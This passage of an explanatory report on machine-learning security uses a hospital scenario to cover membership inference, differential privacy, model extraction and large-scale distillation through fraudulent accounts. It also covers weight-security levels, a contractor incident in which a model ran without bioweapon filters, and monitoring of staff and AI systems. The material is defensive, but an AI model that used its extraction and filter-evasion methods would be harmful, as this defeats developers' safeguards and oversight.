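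Whether that is dangerous depends on how many people on the attacker's list were in the data. Suppose an insurer tests 10,000 customers, of whom 100 were in the training set. At those rates, it would correctly flag about 20 people and wrongly flag 99, so most of its flags would be wrong. If 5,000 of the 10,000 were in the set, it would flag 990 correctly and 50 wrongly, and could be 95% sure of each. The hospital can make the attack harder by showing only an image's place in the queue and not the exact probability, which the attacker needs to measure the model's confidence.

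Someone who steals the classifier's weights can also try to reconstruct the images it was trained on. In 2022 Haim and colleagues recovered recognisable training images from the weights of small networks, each trained on a few hundred images. Their method may not work on a large X-ray model, but the hospital cannot rule out that a better one would.

### The definition of differential privacy

Audits can only test for known attacks. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a computation reveals, and it holds against every attack. Let M be the whole training procedure, which includes some randomness. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that are identical except that one contains a certain patient's record and the other does not. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

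Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The condition must also hold when D and D′ are swapped. If ε is close to zero, the hospital is almost equally likely to get any given model whether or not the patient takes part. An attacker who studies the model can therefore learn very little about whether the patient took part.

The term δ allows for rare failures and should be far smaller than one divided by the number of records. A hospital with 50,000 patient records could publish one of them at random and still meet the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/50,000.

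When δ is zero, the definition limits how sure an attacker can become. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a patient is in the data can grow by a factor of at most e^ε:

odds after seeing the model ≤ e^ε × odds before

An attacker who starts out 50% certain has odds of 1 to 1. If ε is 1, the odds can rise to 2.72 to 1, or 73% certainty. If ε is 8, they can rise to 2,981 to 1, or 99.97%. The last column of the table shows the same calculation for an attacker who starts at 1%.

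| ε | Most an attacker can reach from 50% | Most an attacker can reach from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |

These are upper limits, and known attacks usually achieve much less. With an ε of 8, the hospital might still be well protected in practice, but it would be relying on the attacks being weak, because the guarantee allows near certainty.

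### Training with clipping and noise

The usual way to train a differentially private model is to limit each example's influence and then add noise. For the classifier, one step works like this:

1. The program picks a random batch of X-rays and calculates a separate gradient for each one. Here the gradient is the list of changes to the weights that the image calls for.
2. If a gradient is longer than a fixed limit C, the program shrinks it to length C. This is called clipping.
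3. It adds up the gradients, adds random noise to every number in the total, and divides by the number of images in the batch.
4. It changes the weights according to the result and starts again with a new batch.

In symbols, with B images in the batch and gᵢ as the gradient of image i, the program uses

(1/B) × [ Σ gᵢ × min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

where ‖gᵢ‖ is the length of the gradient and the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σC. Each step reveals a little more about the data, so a separate calculation adds up the privacy loss and gives the final ε.

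Suppose C is 1, σ is 1 and the batch has 500 images. Clipping shrinks an unusual X-ray's gradient from length 5 to length 1, so the image can move the average by at most 1/500. The noise in that direction is typically just as large, so it is hard to tell whether the image was in the batch. But if 200 of the images show the same sign of pneumonia and their gradients point the same way, they can move the average by up to 200/500, or 200 times the typical noise. The model can therefore learn what many patients have in common while learning little about any one of them.

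### What the protection costs

The largest public test of differential privacy in a language model is VaultGemma, a billion-parameter model that Google trained with the method from the start. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives an ε of at most 2 and a δ of about one in nine billion. To keep the noise small relative to the data, Google used batches of about 518,000 text sequences. It then tested roughly a million training samples by giving the model 50 tokens of each and checking whether it reproduced the next 50. Google detected no memorisation in VaultGemma, but found some in every ordinary model in the same family.

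The model is much less capable than an ordinary one of the same size. The table includes a measure from *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) of how many claims in model-written encyclopedia articles were supported by the real articles. GPT-2 dates from 2019.

| Test (score in %) | VaultGemma | Gemma 3, 1 billion parameters | GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters |
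|---|---|---|---|
| Easy school science questions | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing the sensible end of a passage | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Trivia | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |
| Supported claims in science articles | 39.5 | 50.4 | 39.1 |

Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy does not account for the whole gap. But Ramesh and colleagues tested an older and larger model trained on the same mixture of text as VaultGemma, and 50.3% of its claims had support. They used another language model to check the claims, and its judgments often differed from those of human raters, though the humans also found more errors after private training.

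Differential privacy reduces a model's performance less when it is applied only to fine-tuning. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 6 billion parameters on new science articles. The share of supported claims rose from 52.1% to 56.1% without differential privacy and to 53.5% with it, at an ε of 8. Differential privacy removed most of the benefit of the new articles but did not damage the model's existing knowledge.

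The loss falls mainly on rare facts. In another experiment, Ramesh and colleagues taught a small model invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries. Without noise, the model learned a fact that appeared 15 times during training, but with an ε of 13 or less, it failed to learn one that appeared 900 times. They are most worried that private models filled the gaps with false claims instead of leaving them blank.

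This would make a language model much less accurate if it has to recall which drugs interact. The X-ray classifier would lose less accuracy because it relies on patterns that thousands of patients share, though the loss can be greater for small groups of patients.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers one unit of data, and a person may contribute many. VaultGemma's unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, but Google's training mixture could include the same document up to seven times and counted each copy separately. For a document that appears seven times, the limit on ε rises from 2 to about 14, which is high enough that an attacker could become nearly certain the document was in the training data. If the hospital treats each image as a unit and a patient had five X-rays, an ε of 1 per image becomes 5 for the patient, and the attacker's certainty can rise from 50% to 99.3%.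 The hospital should therefore count all of a patient's images as one unit.

Facts that appear in many people's records get even less protection. If 300 patients mention in their messages that a certain surgeon is ill, removing any one patient's messages hardly changes what a model learns about the surgeon. A hereditary disease may likewise appear in the records of a whole family. The hospital can lower the risk by removing such details before training, but it has to know about them first.

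Differential privacy limits only what an attacker can learn about a person because that person's data were in the training set. It does not stop a model from learning general facts that reveal something about an individual. If a classifier trained on a hospital's X-rays learns that a faint pattern on the lung indicates a certain disease, anyone who has a person's X-ray can use the classifier to detect that disease, even if the person never visited the hospital.

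Differential privacy also doesn't cover anything outside the training run. A thief who copies the archive gets the original X-rays, however much noise the training program added. A model that searches records while in use can reveal whatever it finds, so hidden instructions are dangerous even when an assistant's model was trained privately. If a supplier fine-tunes an ordinary model with differential privacy, the text from the first round of training has no protection. A hospital that buys a "differentially private" model should ask for ε and δ, and which unit of data and stages of training the guarantee covers. Ramesh and colleagues' experiments included an ε of 1,311, which meets the definition but gives no useful guarantee.

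### Choosing protection for the two hospital systems

The hospital should not train the assistant on patients' records. The assistant can instead look up a record when needed, and the hospital can later correct or delete that record, which it cannot reliably do with data a model has memorised. The contract should also forbid the supplier from training on patients' messages.

The classifier has to learn from patient images, so the hospital should test how much it memorises. Before using the classifier, the engineers can train a separate copy with a few hundred randomly labelled artificial images and check whether the copy predicts those labels better than chance. They can also run a membership inference attack on images they know were or were not in the training data, and report how many patients it identifies at a 1% false-alarm rate. An average over all patients could hide a few who are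 very exposed, such as those with rare implants.

If both tests find little memorisation, the hospital can reasonably keep the ordinary classifier, show users only the queue position and guard the weights file as it guards the archive. If the tests find strong memorisation, or if the images come from a study of a rare disease, the hospital should train with differential privacy and count each patient as one unit. It should then measure how many more pneumonias the private version misses, because that version will read X-rays from the same patients whose privacy it protects.

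## Preventing the model itself from being copied or stolen

Even if a hospital secures the weights file of its X-ray classifier, someone could still send the classifier X-rays and train a new model on its answers, without breaking into anything. The new model would behave much like the original on the kinds of X-ray they sent, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the identical model and can run it without restrictions. Imitators query the classifier the same way honest customers do, so defences against imitation affect those customers too.

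### Recovering a small model exactly

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how easily an outsider can copy a simple model. Suppose a clinic uses logistic regression to estimate the risk of pneumonia from 20 measurements, such as age and temperature. The model has 21 unknown numbers, a weight for each measurement and a constant b. It returns the probability

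p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b))

An attacker who sees the exact probability can reverse the calculation:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w₁x₁ + … + w₂₀x₂₀ + b

Each answer gives one linear equation, so 21 suitable queries are enough to find all 21 numbers. The simplest method is to enter zero for every measurement, which reveals b. If the model returns 0.2, b is ln(0.25), or about −1.39. The attacker then sets one measurement to 1 and leaves the others at zero. If the answer rises to 0.5, the sum is zero, so that measurement's weight is about 1.39. If the clinic rejects impossible values, the attacker can enter measurements for 21 plausible patients instead.

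Tramèr and colleagues copied a series of such models with an average of 41 queries and a maximum of 113. At Google's prices at the time, an attack would have cost less than 10 cents. The number of queries depends on the number of weights, not the amount of training data, so a model trained on a million patients is as easy to copy as one of the same size trained on a thousand. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 weights took 11,125 queries, or five per weight, and the copy matched the original on more than 99.9% of inputs. Returning only a label, without probabilities, made attacks up to 100 times slower but did not prevent them.

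### Why attackers imitate large models instead

An X-ray classifier might have 25 million weights. Even at one query per weight, an attacker submitting 200 images a day would need more than 340 years to recover them all. The equations for a deep network also have no direct solution, so the attacker has to search for weights that fit the answers, and can end up with the wrong ones. A large language model has far more weights, its developer often keeps the design secret, and customers usually see only the words it produces, without their exact probabilities.

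An imitator does not need the original weights, only a model that gives similar answers. Training one model on the outputs of another is called distillation. The training program minimises

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f_w(xᵢ), T(xᵢ))

which is the ordinary training sum with T(xᵢ), the original model's answer, in place of a radiologist's label. An imitator who already has a capable language model needs answers only for the skills it lacks, such as writing software. The new model may have a different design, and it can differ from the original on questions the imitator never asked.

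### The accusations of 2026

Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the disputes of 2026 are about distilling someone else's model without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models this way. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed more than 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

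Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It says the companies, including DeepSeek and MiniMax, got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the companies' prompts with other customers' requests. Some of DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which gives a model in training more to learn from than the answer alone. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, account data and, in some cases, other firms' observations. It published totals and descriptions but not the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check the attribution.

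The US government made similar accusations on 8 September, in the NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies Anthropic had accused. They alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

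The advisory contains at least one mistake. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, but those models came out in August and September 2025. They also list GPT-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI lets anyone download that model. The volume of text also does not show that distillation was the core of the strategy. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion are a small share, but the later rounds of training use much less text and strongly affect the skills customers notice.

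China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day that the charges were "baseless and without legal basis", according to the translation in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and accused the United States of double standards because American companies distil Chinese models. It also objected to user agreements that exclude whole regions. The ministry defended distillation in general but did not address the alleged fake accounts. Its comparison with American companies is also incomplete, because Chinese companies have published many of their models for others to use. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately comment, according to the Associated Press report in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims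 of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026).

Critics also object that the complaining companies trained their own models on other people's work without permission. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that building a library of pirated copies was not. The objection does not justify the use of fake accounts, but it does make it hard for the companies to argue that learning from someone else's output is wrong in itself. If they argue this, they have to accept that they owe something to the writers and illustrators whose work they used. Otherwise, their complaint has to rest on the deception and the broken agreements.

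### Whether imitation is theft

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had alleged a violation of "corporate law", but Anthropic's statement refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions. An imitator receives answers that the developer's system sent to a customer, and the developer still has its model. Trade secret law in the United States and the European Union generally allows people to study a lawfully obtained product to work out how it functions, though a contract may forbid it. "Breach of contract" therefore describes unauthorised distillation better than "theft" does, and "fraud" may fit if the customer lied about who they were. Copying a weights file without permission is much closer to the ordinary meaning of theft.

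Anthropic also argues that distillation is a safety risk, regardless of who owns the answers, because a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as its refusal to help with biological weapons. This is a good reason to protect the most dangerous capabilities. However, an imitator can add its own safeguards, and a company that develops the same capabilities independently can leave them out.

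When a supplier reports an "attempted theft", the hospital should ask what happened. If a rival collected the model's answers to its own questions, the hospital's patients are probably unaffected. If an intruder reached the supplier's servers, the hospital needs to know whether those servers also held patients' messages.

### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US research organisation RAND, explains why the weights of the most advanced models need special protection. GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train, but someone who obtained the weights of such a model could run it for less than half a cent per thousand tokens. RAND interviewed more than 30 experts and described five levels of security, each of which adds to the measures of the one before.

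| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Regular updates, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but hinders copying |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking groups in their standard operations | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave |
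| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network, except those serving customers |

SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible.

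The SL4 limit on outgoing data works because the largest models are very large files. A thief could copy 2 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second office connection in about 27 minutes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to 1 megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, which gives staff time to notice. That rate still allows roughly 250,000 tokens of text per second, though it would be too slow for a popular video service. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether such limits work and how much they would hurt legitimate use.

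*SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the framework's fifth level into detailed requirements for data centres. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach to the know-how behind a model. An employee can give away some of this know-how in a brief conversation, which a limit on outgoing data would not prevent.

### What developers promise about insiders

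The G7 code recommends that developers guard weights against insiders as well as outsiders, but developers decide how far to go. Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose current version took effect on 8 July, separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 security for models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, or that could fully automate AI research. It says it cannot commit to following these recommendations if its competitors do not, because less careful companies would then determine the pace of AI development. For models that reach the weapons threshold, it plans protections at least as strong as its existing ASL-3 standard.

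That standard covers only some insiders. Anthropic narrowed it on 14 May 2025 to exclude all sophisticated insiders and anyone working under a state's influence, according to the policy's revision history (Anthropic, 2026). Until then, it had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic first applied the standard to a model eight days after the change. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop insider threats.

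The July 2026 policy makes a more ambitious recommendation for the industry. Once AI can automate AI research, developers should be able to show that even malicious employees with the highest access could not use the models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects this to require controls on everyone up to the chief executive. Its own plan for that stage includes keeping logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems.

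In 2024 Anthropic planned to require several people's approval for access to model weights, make that access temporary, and plant files of fake weights that would set off an alarm if anyone touched them. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, however, Anthropic (2026) was sceptical that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 also used RAND's scale and recommended SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research.

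Outsiders have little way to check these promises. The essay *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate spies, which would include spies at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Such a promise is hard to keep for a company that relies on other firms' data centres. Anthropic removes details from its public roadmap to avoid helping attackers, but gives the full version to every full-time employee. This lets staff hold the company to its goals, but it also gives any malicious employee access to those details.

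### Leaks and unauthorised use

RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cited leaks of models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Meta had given its model to selected researchers, and someone posted a copy online. A developer therefore has to consider the risk of a leak from anyone who holds a legitimate copy, as does a hospital that lends its classifier to a partner.

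People can also misuse a model without taking its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to obtain an access key. They used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the route was open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. Anthropic contained the incident within 90 minutes of learning of it and found that nobody had taken weights or customer data.

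CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* describes what was probably the same incident, unauthorised access through a supplier in the same month. Strong protection for the weights file would not have prevented it, because the contractors used the model where it was already running. Developers could still do more to report thefts. A policy proposal Anthropic published in June 2026 would classify any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights as a "critical safety incident".

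### What the defences cost honest users

A limit on the number of requests per account slows an imitator down, but the campaigns Anthropic described used many accounts. They made sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts, an average of about 670 each, though Moonshot used only hundreds of accounts for 3.4 million exchanges, or more than 3,400 each. A busy programmer could reach 670 in a few weeks, so a limit low enough to stop a campaign with that average would also stop the programmer. Developers therefore also look for patterns across accounts, such as shared payment methods and synchronised requests.

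Identity checks make it harder to open thousands of accounts. Anthropic has tightened checks on educational, security research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters exploited most. Honest students and small companies then have to wait longer or prove more about themselves, and the copies of their identity documents can also be stolen. Regional bans also exclude people with no connection to the accused companies.

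A developer has to examine customers' messages to search for suspicious patterns, and a hospital's messages contain medical details. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a service that combines automated monitoring for misuse with a promise not to retain customers' data. Such a service would suit a hospital better than one that keeps long-term logs, although the monitoring software still has to process each message.

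Less detailed answers give an imitator less to learn from. The hospital already shows only an X-ray's place in the queue, which is all its staff need to decide what to read next. But this would withhold useful information from a doctor who wanted to know how uncertain the classifier was. Developers of language models can likewise hide a model's reasoning, but that makes it harder for customers to spot mistakes in the reasoning.

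The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering answers to users suspected of copying a model, to make the answers less useful for training. This could be dangerous for the hospital. Its assistant sends 400 messages a day with the same standing instructions, or 146,000 similar prompts a year, and Anthropic treats repetition as one sign of distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. If the supplier wrongly suspected the hospital, it could give patients worse answers without anyone noticing. The hospital's contract should forbid the supplier from secretly degrading answers and require it to refuse suspicious requests openly and telephone the hospital.

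A watermark can help a developer find out afterwards whether someone used its answers. One method uses a secret key to divide the possible next tokens into two halves at each step, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose from the favoured half. Ordinary text would contain about as many favoured tokens as others. If g of n tokens are favoured, the developer calculates

z = (g − n/2) / √(n/4)

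If 130 of 200 tokens are favoured, z is about 4.2, and a count that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in 50,000 texts. Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a model trained on watermarked text can pick up a detectable trace of the preference. Rewording the text before training weakens the trace. Watermarking can also make text slightly worse, and it can't be applied to words with no acceptable substitute, such as drug names.

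Isolated storage mainly affects the developer's own staff, who cannot easily copy a model for an experiment or connect outside equipment to repair a fault. It could also make outages longer for customers, because at SL5 RAND would forbid connecting an outside device to the isolated network even to fix a critical problem.

### What a stolen model could reveal about patients

Someone who stole the assistant's weights from the supplier would learn nothing about the hospital's patients, provided the supplier had kept its promise not to train on their messages. Theft of the classifier is a greater risk to patients' privacy because it was trained on their data.

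Tramèr and colleagues showed how copying a model can expose the people in its training data. They used 41,216 queries to build an approximate copy of a model that recognised the faces of 40 people. Then, on their own computer, they searched for the image that the copy matched most strongly to each person, and recovered all 40 faces. Doing this through the original service would have taken about 800,000 queries. The same search on the hospital's classifier would reveal less. Its only labels are "pneumonia" and "clear", so the result would probably resemble a typical diseased lung and not any one patient's. Some other kinds of model contain training examples, and a hospital should treat a copy of such a model as a copy of the records.

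A thief with the classifier's weights could test whether a given patient was in the training data. Limiting queries and hiding exact probabilities would no longer protect the hospital, because the thief could run the stolen copy on any image as often as they liked and see the exact probabilities. They might also recover traces of memorised images, or prepare altered X-rays that fool the original classifier.

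The classifier has 25 million weights at four bytes each, so its weights file takes up 100 megabytes and fits on any memory stick. Even at 1 megabyte per second, a thief could copy it in under two minutes, so slowing outgoing data would do little. The hospital should concentrate on keeping fewer copies and letting fewer people open them. It should keep the working copy on one server that accepts an image and returns a place in the queue, and require two people to approve any export. Backups, old versions and copies on engineers' laptops need the same protection, because a thief will look for the least guarded copy.

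For a model that reads chest X-rays, the hospital needs the part of SL3 that deals with insiders, but not SL4 or SL5, because an employee who leaves for a competitor is more likely to steal the model than a foreign intelligence agency is. If a copy gets out, retraining the classifier will not change the stolen file, and the hospital will have to work out which patients' images were used to train that version and whether to warn them. It should therefore keep a list of the training images for each version, stored separately from the weights.

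## Weighing security against accuracy, fairness, privacy and openness

Some protections that would make the hospital's systems more secure could also harm its patients. For example, a classifier that resists altered images may miss more illnesses, and software that monitors for attackers also has to monitor legitimate users. Much of the best-known evidence for these conflicts dates from 2018 and 2019, and newer work has changed some of the conclusions.

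### Accuracy lost to hardening

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that the data themselves can create a conflict between ordinary accuracy and robustness. Suppose an X-ray has one strong feature, such as a white patch, that matches the right label 95% of the time, and thousands of faint features that each match only slightly more often than chance. A classifier that averages the faint features can be right more than 99% of the time, because their errors cancel out. But an attacker can make them all point to the wrong label by shifting each one slightly. A classifier that relies only on the patch resists this attack but is right only 95% of the time.

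If the strong feature is right with probability p and a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most

δ × p / (1 − p)

"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" describes a simple classification task in which one feature matches the correct label 95% of the time and many others are each only weakly correlated with it. On this task, a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data gets at most 19% right under attack, however much data it learned from. In an experiment on the image dataset CIFAR-10, adversarial training (training on images altered to cause errors) raised accuracy under attack from 0% to 41.9% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 92.2% to 79.6%.

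Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, found the same pattern in five collections of small medical images. Adversarial training lowered ordinary accuracy by between 2 and 12 percentage points, and accuracy on tissue slides fell from 88.6% to 76.1%. Under attack, the undefended models got almost no images right, while the hardened models got 57% to 74% right. The hardened models also handled blurred or noisy images better in every collection except the pneumonia X-rays, which the hospital would care about most.

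Researchers still disagree about whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that it persists in one simple setting even with unlimited data. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) describes an opposing view that the loss occurs because models are too simple for the task. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, improved both kinds of accuracy by adding unlabelled images to adversarial training. Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, hardened a model that judges the quality of CT scans. The success rate of a strong attack fell from about 50% to 7%, and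 the model performed its task as well as before. However, they scanned a plastic test object, which varies far less than patients do.

The conflict between security and accuracy has at least become milder. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports 94.2% ordinary accuracy and 48.3% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, after training a larger network on attacks of many strengths. Including more unaltered images in training raised ordinary accuracy by 0.4 points and lowered accuracy under attack by 1.6. Taking the defence too far sacrifices accuracy for little extra security. In *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025), training one model against larger changes than usual lowered its ordinary accuracy by 4.5 points and raised its accuracy under attack by 0.2.

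### Who bears the loss

The average effect of adversarial training on accuracy can hide large differences between classes. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *To be Robust or to be Fair*, found that it raised the error rate on unaltered pictures from 1.8% to 6.1% for cars, but from 11.3% to 34.8% for cats. Cats also gained less protection, as the trained model still got 82.7% of them wrong under attack, compared with 34.3% of cars.

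Xu and colleagues use two groups of points, one tightly clustered and one spread out, to explain how adversarial training can make a classifier less accurate on one group. An ordinary classifier already makes more mistakes on the spread-out group. Adversarial training prepares for an attacker who pushes each group towards the other. The boundary that makes the fewest errors under this attack lies closer to the spread-out group, so more of that group's points end up on the wrong side. If pneumonias vary more than healthy lungs do, adversarial training could increase missed pneumonias while overall accuracy barely changes.

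*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reduces such gaps by giving the worst-performing classes more weight in training, though it leaves part of their cause unexplained. *GF-Score* (2026) cites gaps of more than 30 points between classes and offers a way to measure them without attacking or retraining the model.

### Hardening and privacy

Adversarial training can also make a model reveal more about whose data it was trained on. It teaches the model to give the same answer when a training image is changed slightly, which gives each of those images more influence on the model. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) reports that one adversarially trained model was right on 99% of its training images and 87% of new ones, compared with 100% and 95% for an ordinary model. The wider gap makes it easier to tell which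 images were used in training.

Song and colleagues measured an attacker's advantage as twice the improvement over guessing, so an attack that is right 60% of the time has an advantage of 20%. Hardening multiplied the advantage by up to 3.5 on CIFAR-10 and 4.5 on a collection of faces. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that researchers had overstated the power of a leading attack. Good protection came, without reducing accuracy, from standard measures against overfitting, which is when a model fits its training examples much better than new ones. Since hardening tends to increase overfitting, the hospital should test the hardened version separately.

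Conversely, protecting training data can make a model easier to fool. Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied attackers who have a face-recognition model's weights and try to reconstruct the faces it learned. Among defences against this, each percentage-point reduction in leakage came with a loss of 0.31 to 5.4 points of accuracy under attack, depending on how much the attacker could alter an image. When the researchers reversed adversarial training, so that the model relied on patterns that mean nothing to people, the share of reconstructions that succeeded fell from 84% to 6.5%. This trade-off matters less for the X-ray classifier, whose labels do not stand for individual people.

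### Privacy noise and small groups

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) showed in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy* that the clipping and noise used in differential privacy can reduce accuracy most for small groups. They trained a model to read handwritten digits but gave it only 500 examples of the digit 8, less than a tenth of the usual number. Training with differential privacy lowered accuracy on 8s from 97% to 77%, but on 2s only from 99% to 98%.

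A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s. The model learned the common digits quickly, so they soon called for only small changes to the weights, while the 8s still called for large ones. Clipping therefore reduced the influence of the 8s most, and the noise easily masked what remained.

Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, found that private training widened the accuracy gap between groups in four of six datasets. Choosing the training settings specifically for the private model narrowed the gap in two of those four.

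Chest X-ray models lose much less accuracy to privacy protection if they are first trained on other chest X-rays rather than everyday photographs. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, used 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. At an ε of at most 1, privacy protection lowered the average AUROC by 17.8 points for models first trained on photographs, but by only 5.1 for models first trained on X-rays. For the models first trained on X-rays, the gap between the best and worst age groups grew only from 3.9 to 4.4 points. Patients aged 70 and over usually fared worst. However, the X-rays used in the first round of training also come from patients, and protecting them as well lowered AUROC by about five more points.

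The hospital also has to decide what it means by fairness. *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (2026) cites a private and fair model trained on census data that was 83.0% accurate, compared with 84.1% for an ordinary model. "Fair" meant that groups received favourable predictions at similar rates. The hospital should aim to miss an equally small share of pneumonia cases in each age group, even if older patients have pneumonia more often.

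### Explanations and monitoring

Radiologists may want a heat map of the pixels that most affected an image classifier's answer. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) showed that such explanations can reveal whether an image was in the training data. The values in a heat map tend to vary more when an image lies close to the boundary between two labels. Training pushes the training images away from that boundary, so unusually even values suggest that the image was one of them.

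*SoK* (2026), a review of these attacks, cautions that the rate of leakage varies with the size of the images, the number of labels and the amount of overfitting. *DeepLeak* (2026) works on explanations that leak less. More simply, the hospital could show heat maps only to radiologists, who can already open the archive, and have a doctor explain the result to the patient. Hardening a model can make its maps clearer. In one of Mouton and colleagues' examples, the hardened model's map of a CT scan concentrated on the anatomy around the kidney, while the ordinary model's looked almost like noise.

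Monitoring intrudes on patients more directly. Suppose that 20 of the assistant's 146,000 messages a year are attacks, and that a detector catches 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of other messages. Staff would receive 18 real alerts and about 1,460 false ones, so nearly 99% of the messages they opened would come from innocent patients. These numbers are invented, but false alerts typically outnumber real ones when attacks are rare. People who know that strangers may read their messages might not mention drug use or violence at home, and their care would suffer.

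The hospital can avoid most of this by monitoring what the assistant does instead of what patients write. Software can alert staff when the assistant tries to open a second patient's record, and they can look at the attempted action before deciding whether they need to read the message. This would miss an attacker who only wants forbidden advice, so the hospital might still scan for a few dangerous requests. It should tell patients what it scans for, who can read a flagged message and when it deletes the logs.

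### The dispute over open weights

Some developers publish a language model's weights so that anyone can download and run it, and they cannot recall the weights afterwards. If somebody finds a serious flaw, the developer can release a corrected version, but each user has to install it, and criminals can keep the old one. Microsoft, by contrast, could fix the EchoLeak flaw for every customer at once because Copilot runs on its servers. People who have the weights can also practise attacks with unlimited queries, or retrain the model to remove its refusals.

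On the other hand, outsiders can examine an open model for backdoors and other weaknesses without asking the developer's permission. A hospital can run the model on its own machines, so patients' messages never reach a supplier. It can also keep using a version it has tested, whereas the supplier of a hosted model may replace that version.

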